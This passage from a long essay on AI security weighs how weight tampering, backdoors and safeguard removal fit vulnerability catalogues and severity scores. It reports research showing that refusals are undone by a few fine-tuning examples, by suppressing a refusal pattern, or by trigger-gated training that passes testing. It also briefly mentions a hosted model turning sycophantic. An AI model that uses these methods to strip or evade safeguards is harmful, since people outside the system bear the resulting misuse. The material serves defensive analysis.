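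Neither hashes nor signatures help against tampering before release. If an insider edits the weights on Monday and the developer signs them on Tuesday, the signature certifies the edited version. The fingerprint that OWASP recommends taking after training could reveal Monday's edit, but not a backdoor that the insider planted during training. The xz attacker spent two years becoming a trusted contributor, so proof that a release came from the project would not have protected against the attack.

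A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it might name the original model, the datasets used for fine-tuning and the tools that converted the file. It would be most useful for tracing which models were derived from another. If a popular model turned out to have a backdoor, anyone could search the lists for models based on it and test those. A signature on the original can't be used to find them, because each derived model is a new file from a new publisher.

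But the publisher writes the list, so a dishonest one can falsify it. Huynh and Hardouin complained that nobody could prove which data and code had produced a given set of weights, and their company proposed using secure hardware to prove this. That would make it harder to lie about the training, but it would not reveal poisoned data that the developer had used unknowingly.

The list is more useful if someone checks it against the weights. Zeng and colleagues recommend that sites such as Hugging Face compare each uploaded model with the original its publisher says it is based on, and show the model's origin and audit status before anyone downloads it. If a publisher says a file is only a compressed copy, the differences should look like the effects of compression. A few neurons that differ sharply would be suspicious even if the signature is valid, and the site could find them without knowing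 the backdoor's trigger.

If an insider tampered with the original before its release, this comparison won't reveal it, because every unaltered copy will match the tampered file. The developer might still find the change by comparing the released weights with versions it saved during training, but outsiders seldom have those.

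## Removal of safeguards by fine-tuning or weight changes

Unlike someone who installs a backdoored weight file, a person who runs a model with its safeguards removed may not have been deceived, because they often removed the safeguards themselves. Vulnerability catalogues are useful mainly because people who run flawed software want to fix it, but this person may prefer the model without safeguards.

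### Why further training undoes refusals

A model that refuses to help with a weapon may still have the relevant knowledge. It learned the chemistry in pre-training, and safety training later made a refusal the more likely answer. Someone can reverse this by making refusals less likely again, without having to teach the model anything dangerous.

Fine-tuning can easily have this effect. The training program looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that makes the answers in the new examples as likely as possible:

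$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the user's message in example $i$, and $a_i$ is the answer the model should learn to give. The formula has no term that rewards keeping the old refusals, so if the change that best fits the new examples also weakens them, the program will still make it.

Some people remove safeguards by editing the weights directly. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites earlier research that traced refusal largely to a single pattern in a model's internal activity. Without further training, suppressing that pattern can stop a model from refusing requests.

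### Ten examples in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service and a small Llama 2 model from its open weights. They gave each model 330 requests that OpenAI's or Meta's usage policy prohibited, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating before and after fine-tuning.

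| Training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo (hosted) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters (open weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca, a harmless general dataset | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly, another harmless dataset | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200, so the model's size offered little protection.

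The results for harmless data matter more for classification because they involve no attacker. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may partly forget its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

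### Measurements on newer models

These models are now old, and a high compliance rate can mislead if the altered model has become too incompetent to be useful. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems. They tested 21 open-weight models, mostly from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, against nine kinds of tampering. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that were compliant, specific and convincing.

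For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 0.93 in a smaller experiment. Without the limit on lost ability, one Qwen3 model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may agree to every request and be of little use.

Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, though by less. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The 0.35 probably overstates what an ordinary company would see, because Hossain and colleagues tried many training settings and kept the most harmful result.

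There is less public evidence about the largest models. Adam Hadley, who directs the group Tech Against Terrorism, writes in CTC Sentinel (2026) that removing safeguards gets harder as models grow, but that researchers have demonstrated it on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. His group also tested two altered models that third parties had put on public sites, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. Those figures don't measure the quality of the help, and Hadley acknowledges that models without safeguards can perform measurably worse than the originals.

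### Training models to resist tampering

Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. One method, TAR, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the original weights so that the model still refuses after an attack. Another, SEAM, is designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability, so that the attacker is left with a useless model.

Kuo and colleagues tested both defences with two simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test. TAR generally held up better than SEAM. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a published TAR model had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended version, but scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version.

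A model that resists one attack may not resist another. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026), of the AI company Reflection, trained a model to keep refusing after one kind of weight edit. After the edit, it still refused at least 89% of the time, while an ordinary model stopped refusing altogether. Fine-tuning overcame both models' refusals within eight training steps, the smallest number tested.

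Published claims about these defences also tend to be too optimistic. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when outsiders attack the same kinds of defences, the best last only several hundred steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a model that resisted thousands of steps.

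A more ambitious approach is to delete the dangerous knowledge, so that a model without safeguards has little to offer. Proud and Fram define success roughly as follows:

$$\Delta U \le \epsilon, \qquad \max_{a,\, f} M_f(\mathrm{cast}(a(\theta))) \le \tau$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\Delta U$ | The loss of other, useful abilities, which must stay within $\epsilon$ |
| $a(\theta)$ | The weights after an attack $a$ that fits the attacker's budget |
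| $\mathrm{cast}$ | Rounding the weights to the precision of the file people actually use |
| $M_f$ | The model's remaining ability when someone tests it with questions in format $f$ |
| $\tau$ | The most of the dangerous ability that may remain |

The maximum makes this standard demanding, because a method fails if even one attack succeeds or one way of asking reveals the knowledge. None of the methods Proud and Fram tested passed. In place of dangerous knowledge, Proud and Fram used harmless stand-ins, such as knowledge of the programming language Perl. In five models they removed much of the ability to write Perl without much damage to other skills, but training on eight examples restored at least half of the lost ability in each model. These models were small, and the results might differ for large ones or for real weapons knowledge.

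A developer evaluating a defence could misjudge the model by testing a more precise copy than the one it releases. In the weakest recovery attack, rounding the weights to the lower precision that developers usually publish erased 82% of the ability the attacker had regained. Rounding is not a defence, though, because nearly all of the regained ability survived it in stronger attacks.

Filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data seems more durable, because the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best for whole technical fields and doesn't make refusals more durable. Removing the safeguards from a filtered model is therefore less useful, but no harder. The model can also still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example in a scientific paper.

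### Four cases

These experiments show that people can remove safeguards cheaply, but whether doing so exploits a vulnerability depends on who makes the change and where.

| Case | Who authorised it? | Whose policy was broken? | Who is harmed? | Who could fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer weakens safeguards by accident on a hosted service | The host, which sells fine-tuning | The customer's own, and perhaps the host's | The customer and the people who use its product | The host or the customer |
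| A customer does it on purpose there | The host authorised fine-tuning, but not for this | The host's | Third parties, and perhaps the host | The host |
| The holder of an open-weight model does it on their own machine | The developer, by releasing the weights | At most, the developer's terms of use | Third parties | Nobody, for that copy |
| Someone republishes the altered model as the original | Nobody | The downloader's and the website's | People who download it, and their users | The website, or downloaders who check the file |

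Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a hosted model as a tutor for high school students. The data is harmless and the company uses the service as intended, but a student can now get answers that the original model would have refused to give. The term "vulnerability" fits this case fairly well even though there is no attacker during training, because someone can exploit the result later. The flaw is in the service, which turns a safe model and safe data into an unsafe product without warning the customer. The host could test each fine-tuned model before handing it over. The company could also test the model, but it may not think to do so because it trusts the original model's safeguards too much.

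A customer who deliberately removes safeguards has permission to fine-tune the model, but presumably not for this purpose. This is a bit like an employee using a valid password to copy files for a competitor. Screening the training data may not stop the customer. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing overtly harmful, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 87.3%. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the examples.

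Testing the finished model can fail too. Qi and colleagues trained a version that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without a trigger and 63.3% with it. A tester who didn't know the trigger would find the safeguards mostly intact, but a customer who knew it could often get around them. "Vulnerability" fits this case well because the host has a rule, a customer has found a way around its enforcement, and the host can delete the model, close the account and improve its checks. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication, as they might have done with an ordinary software bug, although some vendors' reporting rules exclude safety flaws.

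A model republished without its safeguards is a supply-chain problem like PoisonGPT. A company that wanted the safeguards has installed a model that lacks them, and a hash check would reveal the substitution. There is a good case that the file counts as a vulnerability under the CVE rules because it is a maliciously modified product.

Whether a republished model deceives its users depends largely on its label, however. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and sites often list such models as "uncensored" or something similar. Someone who downloads one gets what they asked for. Honest republication is therefore more like the private owner's case, except that many more people can use the result.

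### The authorised attacker

Removal of safeguards by a private owner is the hardest case because the attack crosses no security boundary. A licence may forbid harmful uses, but breaking it does not bypass a security control, and the developer is unlikely to find out. Hadley points out that a model running on private hardware has no account, log or filter, and no provider who could withdraw access.

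The victim also has no software to update. If the owner uses the model to plan a fraud, the person who loses money may never have used an AI model. Only the owner, who removed the safeguards, could install a safer one. In the LiteLLM case, by contrast, the companies at risk could protect themselves by installing the patch.

The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, people found that an update had made the hosted model GPT-4o too flattering and that it sometimes encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. It could publish a version with stronger safeguards, but copies people had already downloaded would still work.

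An owner's permission doesn't by itself settle whether removing a safeguard exploits a security flaw. Makers of phones and games consoles build locks meant to restrict even the device's owner, and they treat ways around them as security flaws. But these companies design the hardware and can often send it updates or cut off its online services. A developer that publishes ordinary weights can't enforce its safeguards in any of these ways.

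A CVE record would also contain little useful information. It would list every version of the model as affected, with no fix, and Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that nearly the same record would apply to every other open-weight model. If this is a flaw, the whole class of products has it, which makes it more like a weakness than a vulnerability.

### Filing it as poisoning

OWASP's 2026 list places fine-tuning subversion under poisoning, which has some advantages. Both attacks can use a small amount of training to change a model's behaviour while leaving its general abilities mostly intact. A company that buys a fine-tuned model therefore has reason to test whether it still refuses harmful requests, as well as whether it has a backdoor. The grouping also makes it easier for hosts to recognise that a customer's training data can be an attack.

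Treating safeguard removal as poisoning obscures a difference in who is harmed. Poisoning usually harms the model's owner, but here the owner is the attacker and the people at risk are outside the organisation. A company that assesses only risks to itself could therefore overlook them.

Accidental weakening of safeguards fits poorly under "poisoning" because nobody has planted anything, and the training data might pass every check for malicious content. A team that looked there for guidance could spend its time searching for bad examples when it should be testing whether the finished model still refuses harmful requests.

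Kiribuchi and colleagues instead gave "adversarial fine-tuning" its own category, separate from both data poisoning and model poisoning. They classed its main effect as bypassing safeguards, an effect it shares with prompt injection. In 2025 they found no matching entry in NIST's taxonomy of attacks or in MITRE ATLAS. Their category describes what the attacker does more clearly and would help people find the right literature. However, the remedies they suggest, controlled access to fine-tuning and continuous monitoring, both depend on someone hosting the model, so they don't work on a private copy.

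### Misuse, or a decision to release

Many people would say that the private owner is misusing a product, not exploiting a security flaw, and that the real question is whether the developer should have released it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take roughly this approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which they wrote for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. They list deliberate removal of safeguards under misuse and unintended weakening under accidents.

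On this view, the developer should assume before release that someone will remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend full release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for "uncensored" or maliciously fine-tuned versions. A riskier model might go to vetted researchers first or be available only through a hosted service, and the developer would suspend release of any model that crossed certain red lines. Vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 first, wider access followed, and the weights were released last.

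They would also ask how much danger a model adds to what people can already get. If a similar model without safeguards is already available, another one may change little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, though it recommended preparing to act as models improved. Open-weight models have since become much more capable, but as recently as November 2026 Proud and Fram judged that these models had not reached the level at which deleting dangerous knowledge from their weights becomes critical.

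In the private owner's case, this view is more convincing than the vulnerability view. It gives responsibility to the developer, the only party that could have prevented the harm, at the only time it could have done so. If the developer has planned for the loss of its safeguards, the loss doesn't reveal an undiscovered flaw. Z.AI has an obvious interest in leaving release decisions to developers, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes them, and a regulator could apply the same test.

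The argument doesn't extend to the other cases. If a host's service silently weakens a tutoring model, or a customer can evade the host's checks, the host has a defect to repair. The customer's deliberate evasion is accurately called "misuse", but the checks still need fixing. A company with a falsely labelled model also needs a warning, whatever the original developer decided about release.

A sensible release decision also requires the kind of evidence that security testing provides. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Hadley wants every developer of such models to try to remove its own safeguards and publish the results. He was not aware of any developer that had done so for a major release. He seems to have overlooked gpt-oss, but one example does not make this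 standard practice.

The misuse argument also weakens if a developer advertises its safeguards as tamper-resistant. Customers may then rely on that claim, and a regulator may have accepted it as a reason to allow the release. An outsider who removes the safeguards for a few dollars has found a specific defect in a named product, which is close to what the CVE rules require of a flaw in an imperfect defence. The developer still couldn't repair the copies people had downloaded, but others could learn from a public record that they should stop relying on the claim.

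## Severity scores, incident counts and defensive priorities

A flaw with a CVE record usually gets a CVSS score, which security teams have long used to decide what to fix first. The scores measure damage to computer systems, but attacks on model weights often cause harm outside those systems.

### Three scores from one formula

CVSS 3.1 uses a formula short enough to work through by hand. An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw. One of them, called scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond the component that has the flaw. If it doesn't, the calculation is:

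$$\text{ISS} = 1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A), \qquad \text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \text{ISS}$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

The base score is Impact plus Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If Impact is zero, the score is zero however easy the attack is.

| Term | What the analyst decides | Answer used here | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
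| $AV$ | Where the attacker can attack from | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| $AC$ | Whether the attack needs special conditions | It doesn't | 0.77 |
| $PR$ | Whether the attacker needs an account | No account | 0.85 |
| $UI$ | Whether another person has to do something | Yes, load the file | 0.62 |
| $C$, $I$, $A$ | How much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses | Differs by case | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

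With these answers, Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.84. The same answers can describe a model file that runs malicious code when someone loads it, a weight file with a backdoor, and an open-weight model whose owner removes the safeguards. They fit the last case awkwardly, because the attacker and the user are the same person, but this doesn't change the score.

| Case | Losses | ISS | Impact | Sum | Score |
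|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs when the file loads | High for all three | 0.915 | 5.87 | 8.71 | 8.8, high |
| Backdoored weights | High for integrity only | 0.56 | 3.60 | 6.43 | 6.5, medium |
| Owner removes safeguards | None | 0 | 0 | Not used | 0.0, none |

The CVSS formula does not cause these differences. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared CVSS scores with those from the closest scoring systems that fully agreed with recorded expert opinions. The scores differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. The 2.3-point gap between malicious code and backdoored weights comes entirely from the analyst's answers about what the victim loses.

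### What the numbers leave out

The 8.8 is the most reliable of the three scores. Malicious code can read, change or delete whatever the user can, so all three losses should be rated "high". The main doubt is whether loading a file counts as an action by the user. If the analyst decides it doesn't, $UI$ rises to 0.85 and the score to 9.8, the score the PyTorch loading flaw received. A team would treat either score as urgent.

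The 6.5 is much less stable because it assumes that the backdoor only makes the model's output wrong. Suppose the model runs a coding agent with permission to execute commands, and the backdoor makes it download the attacker's program. The attacker could then steal and delete files too, which raises the score to 8.8, the same as for malicious code. If the damage also spreads to other systems, the score becomes 9.6. An analyst might instead decide that the attack needs special conditions, because the attacker can't be sure the trigger will ever appear. That lowers the score to 5.3 if the backdoor only makes the output wrong.

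The same weight file could score from 5.3 to 9.6, depending on what people connect it to and how the analyst treats triggers. Ordinary software has this problem too, but a library usually has a narrower range of uses than a language model.

CVSS scores also reflect little about how hard a flaw is to repair. Analysts can adjust a version 3.1 base score for whether a fix is available, but an official fix lowers the score and the lack of one never raises it. A backdoor that would take weeks of retraining to remove gets the same base score as one the developer can remove by restoring yesterday's file. The score doesn't reflect how many fine-tuned copies have inherited the backdoor, either.

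For the owner who removes safeguards, 0.0 is the correct CVSS score because the owner's files are still private, the model does what the owner wants, and the computer still works. The people at risk are outside the system, such as the victim of a fraud the model helps to plan. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". A team could easily misread a zero as a finding that the change is harmless.

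Removing the safeguards through a hosted fine-tuning service would get a different score. The customer needs an account, which lowers the score, but needs no help from anyone else, which raises it by the same amount. The score is 4.3 if the analyst treats the loss of safeguards as a small loss of integrity for the host, and 6.5 if the analyst treats it as a large one. The altered model might be equally dangerous whether the owner or a customer has changed it, but the scores differ because only the customer has violated the integrity of someone else's system.

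### What CVSS 4.0 changes

CVSS 4.0 scores damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to "subsequent" systems, meaning any others that the attack reaches. For a backdoored coding model, an analyst can record one loss of integrity in the model and another in the software it writes. Version 3.1 had only a yes-or-no question about scope. The analyst still has to guess what the model will be connected to.

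Version 4.0 also has optional fields for how much effort a response takes and whether the system can recover by itself. An analyst could use them to report that a backdoor requires retraining, but they don't affect the score.

The new version doesn't solve the problem in the owner's case, where all six kinds of loss, three for each group of systems, are still "none" at the moment the safeguards are removed. An analyst who counted the fraud victim's email account as a subsequent system would be scoring an imagined crime, because removing the safeguards does nothing to that account until somebody decides to attack it.

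### A score for AI agents

OWASP has been developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the AI system can do. Version 0.8 is for agents. The calculation is:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[ B + (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T \right] \times M$$

| Term | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ | The CVSS 4.0 base score | 0 to 10 |
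| $F$ | The sum of ten factors, such as the agent's independence, its tools, its memory and how hard it is to audit | Each factor is 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| $T$ | Whether anyone has exploited the flaw | 1 for real attacks, 0.97 for a working demonstration, 0.5 for theory only |
| $M$ | The strength of existing defences | 1 for weak or none, 0.83 for partial, 0.67 for strong |

One of OWASP's worked examples resembles data poisoning. A disgruntled employee plants false material in the documents that a company's public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal data. The CVSS score is only 5.8, partly because the employee needs privileged access. The ten factors add up to 7.5, so the agent's abilities add 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1 points, raising the score to 8.9. With strong defences it would be 5.9, close to the CVSS score.

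In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent, for example by limiting its tools or memory, because fixing the underlying flaw wouldn't reduce the risk much. This is also good advice for a company with a backdoored model, since it can remove the model's permissions today but may wait weeks for new weights.

AIVSS is less useful for distinguishing problems by severity. OWASP's ten examples range from low to critical under CVSS, but under AIVSS seven are critical and the other three high. OWASP chose them to illustrate serious risks and assumed weak defences throughout, so a company's actual scores might vary more. Still, a team that used AIVSS to prioritise its work could find nearly every problem rated high or critical.

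None of the ten examples involves altered weights, and the ten factors don't cover where the weights came from or whether the safeguards are intact. When the CVSS score is zero, the formula also oddly gives otherwise identical agents the same score whether their model's safeguards are missing or intact. For an agent with an open-weight model and a factor sum of 6.5, that score would be 10 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 6.3.

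### A scale for jailbreaks

On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 after a report that its safeguards could be bypassed. There was no agreed way to rate how serious the bypass was. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Anthropic then found in its own tests that several weaker models could reproduce the behaviour that had alarmed officials.

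Anthropic has since published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that get a model past its safeguards. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the ratings to find a provisional level.

The draft covers only prompts and cyberattacks, but its axes would carry over fairly well to fine-tuning that removes safeguards. The last column below applies them to an open-weight model.

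| Axis | What earns a high rating | With the safeguards trained away |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker can do things that existing tools can't | Depends on the model and on what else is available |
| Breadth | One technique works for many tasks and targets | Usually high, since the model stops refusing in general |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill | High, because ordinary prompts now work |
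| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High, because researchers have published several methods |

Capability gain matters most because a zero rating for it ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical jailbreak that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody had a tool that could find the flaw, but it would rate zero now that every scanner detects it. By the same logic, removing the safeguards from a mediocre open-weight model adds no capability if a better model without safeguards is already on a public site, but removing them from the most capable open-weight model could reach the top of the scale.

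This is a big improvement on CVSS for the owner's case because it counts what an attacker gains rather than what a system's owner loses. It also fits the view that developers should judge a release by the danger it adds. Assessors may raise the level, but not lower it, when no near-term fix is possible, which is always the case for weights people have already downloaded.

The drawback is that a rating goes out of date as other models improve. Resilient Cyber points out that the axes also leave out what the jailbroken model is connected to. The same bypass would get the same rating in a customer service chatbot as in an agent that controls a company's servers. OWASP's system has ten factors for the agent but none for the knowledge a missing safeguard would have protected. An assessor who wanted to cover both the agent and the knowledge would have to use two unfinished systems.

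### How many AI flaws the CVE list contains

Only recorded flaws have severity scores. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) is the best attempt to count how many of these flaws concern AI. It covers about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri used a system of several AI agents to classify each record as non-AI, "AI Supply Chain" or "Adversarial AI". One part of the system proposed a classification and another criticised it.

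About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, involved AI. Most of these (1.05% of all records, or about 1,340) were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, similar to the bugs in LiteLLM and PyTorch. Only 0.52%, or about 670, were attacks on models. These include attacks that don't target weights or training, so probably far fewer records involve poisoning or weight editing.

The system then sorted the attacks on models into NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which, according to Kiribuchi and colleagues, divides attacks by type of AI system and then by the attacker's objective. Maugeri found some of the categories underrepresented and called for more research on them and more detailed reports. The taxonomy has no category for removing safeguards by fine-tuning, so a lack of reports on it couldn't show up as an empty category.

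Maugeri's published summary doesn't give an error rate, and even a low one would matter for a group this small. If the system wrongly labelled one in 200 of the non-AI records as attacks on models, it would produce about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the whole group. It could also have missed real cases, since many CVE records are only a sentence or two long. Maugeri recommends that later studies also use the full advisories and more advanced models.

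Other counts differ a lot. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, counts 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025 alone, more than Maugeri found in almost five years. The company Expel tracks more than 1,250 across 50 AI vendors. These figures may not conflict, because a bug in an AI company's login page may or may not count as AI-related, but the differences make it unwise to rely on any single percentage. Most AI-related CVEs do seem to be ordinary software flaws.

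### OWASP's incident record

OWASP had always ranked risks by asking practitioners. For its 2026 list, it compared their votes with recorded incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It built classifiers to sort the incidents, 6,639 (86%) of which contained enough detail.

The votes still counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. OWASP chose these weights so that a single noisy year of data wouldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. The incident data can nevertheless move a risk up or down when it differs sharply from the votes, as it did for misinformation, which was near the bottom in the votes and near the top in the incident data.

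Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases even though the risk is not small.

Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti gives the number of poisoning incidents or where poisoning would have ranked without the votes. Its fall from fourth to fifth is not very informative either, because Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third. That pushed both supply chain risks and poisoning down one place without changing their relative order.

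### From missing records to neglected defences

Critics of the catalogues could argue that these gaps lead companies to defend the wrong things. They could say that attacks without an identifier don't get counted, that counts determine what appears in rankings and scanners, and that security teams defend against what appears there. If all of this is true, a company could be badly exposed to attacks on its weights even though all its dashboards show improvement.

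The claim about counting is nearly true by definition for studies of the CVE list, such as Maugeri's. The complaint is also old. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) cited earlier work that identified the tracking and scoring of machine learning vulnerabilities as a gap in practice. At the time, CWE had only one entry on the subject. Some flaws never reach anyone who could assign an identifier. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. OWASP's record is a partial exception, because its database of AI harms can include events without CVE numbers.

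Counts shape some rankings more than others. MITRE calculates the CWE Top 25 from CVE records, combining how often each weakness appears with the average severity of the flaws it caused. Poisoning has no CWE entry, so it can't appear, and even with an entry it would need many records and high severity scores to make the list. OWASP's list is much less sensitive to counts because it weights votes heavily, and poisoning has ranked in its top five in all three editions.

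Vulnerability scanners depend on CVE records, so most of them miss a backdoored weight file that has no record. Some newer tools inspect model files, but mostly for malicious code. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days, also covers only flaws with a CVE number.

An identifier may no longer be enough for scanners to detect a flaw. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every record in its database and gave priority to certain groups, such as flaws in software the federal government uses. It announced that other new flaws would be listed as "Lowest Priority", with no date for analysis, and moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. A weight file from an anonymous uploader would seldom belong to any of the priority groups. Unless the organisation that assigned the identifier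 supplied a machine-readable product name, scanners might not match the record to anything.

NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and anyone can email to request an analysis. That works when a user is worried about a flaw and knows about the service. The cut affects thousands of ordinary bugs in obscure software in the same way and wasn't aimed at AI. But it weakens the idea that CVE numbers alone would bring attacks on weights to defenders' attention.

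The remaining claim, that teams follow the rankings and scanners, has the least evidence, though there is some for severity scores. Resilient Cyber reports that for years US federal agencies set deadlines for fixing flaws mainly by CVSS base score, and that much of the private sector did the same. CISA has since replaced that policy with a decision method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, whose criteria include whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they could automate the attack and whether the affected system is exposed.

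This shows that defenders follow scores when told to, but not that they neglect a threat because no catalogue lists it. Nobody seems to have published a survey or budget study comparing spending on defenses against training attacks with how well the catalogues cover those attacks. Such a study would be difficult because the companies that read the OWASP list closely are probably also the ones that care most about AI security.

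OWASP's results provide some evidence against the claim. Prompt injection has few recorded incidents, but teams spend substantial amounts on it, so their spending evidently doesn't depend on incident counts. Mend.io says practitioners are alert to risks that involve an attacker, including poisoning, but slow to notice the damage from models that are simply wrong. If so, the people who vote on the list may be paying more attention to poisoning than the incidents justify.

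The argument is more convincing for removed safeguards and stolen weights than for poisoning, which is well known and already worries practitioners even without CVE entries. A team is less likely to think to test whether a fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests, because the danger is mostly to other people, the CVSS score may be zero, and OWASP's list mentions the problem only inside the poisoning entry, where an auditor could easily miss it.

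### Whether the attacks are simply rare

There may be few records because there are few attacks. Criminals have easier options, as the LiteLLM case showed. Poisoning a model takes patience, and the attacker may never find out whether the planted text reached a training set. Researchers created most of the known backdoors in language models. Even among ordinary AI-related flaws, Expel found evidence of exploitation for only 4.2% of those it tracks.

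If training attacks are rare, the catalogues have led defenders to the right priorities, whether or not there were good reasons for those priorities. A company with a small security team should probably fix its exposed servers before it worries about the origin of its model's pre-training data.

OWASP's defense effect, in which defences keep incident counts low, is a poor explanation for the low counts of poisoning and weight editing. Companies have filters, tests and limits on permissions to stop prompt injection, but few have any means of finding a backdoor in a large model, and the detectors described earlier miss some backdoors or raise too many false alarms. Limits on what a model may do could prevent some of the damage, but the backdoor would remain in place and uncounted.

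A low incident count doesn't by itself show that defences work, because attacks may also be rare or go unnoticed. For prompt injection, teams can get some evidence from the attempts they blocked, but a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no such record.

In principle, someone could measure how common backdoors are by scanning a large sample of public models. If a share $p$ of public models had edits like those that Zeng and colleagues planted, their detector's rates of correct detections and false alarms imply that it would flag:

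$$0.914\,p + 0.097\,(1-p)$$

The detector would flag 9.70% of the sample if no models were edited and 9.78% if one in a thousand were. To tell these rates apart with reasonable confidence, a researcher would need to scan roughly 525,000 models and know the false alarm rate almost exactly. With detectors like this one, it is about as hard to prove that edited weights are rare as to prove that they are common.

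People have removed the safeguards from thousands of models, so rarity can't explain the lack of records for this attack. It is by far the most common of the three attacks, but it has the weakest case for a CVE number, and its severity score is zero.

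## Reporting a flaw that has no category

Before a flaw can get a CVE identifier or appear in statistics, somebody has to report it to an organisation that will accept the report. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues write in *FLARE-AI* (2026) that researchers who find flaws in AI systems often don't know what to report or where. How much this matters depends on the flaw. Reports about a bug in a library that loads model files, a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, and a fine-tuning service that lets customers remove safeguards would take very different routes.

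### A bug in a model loader

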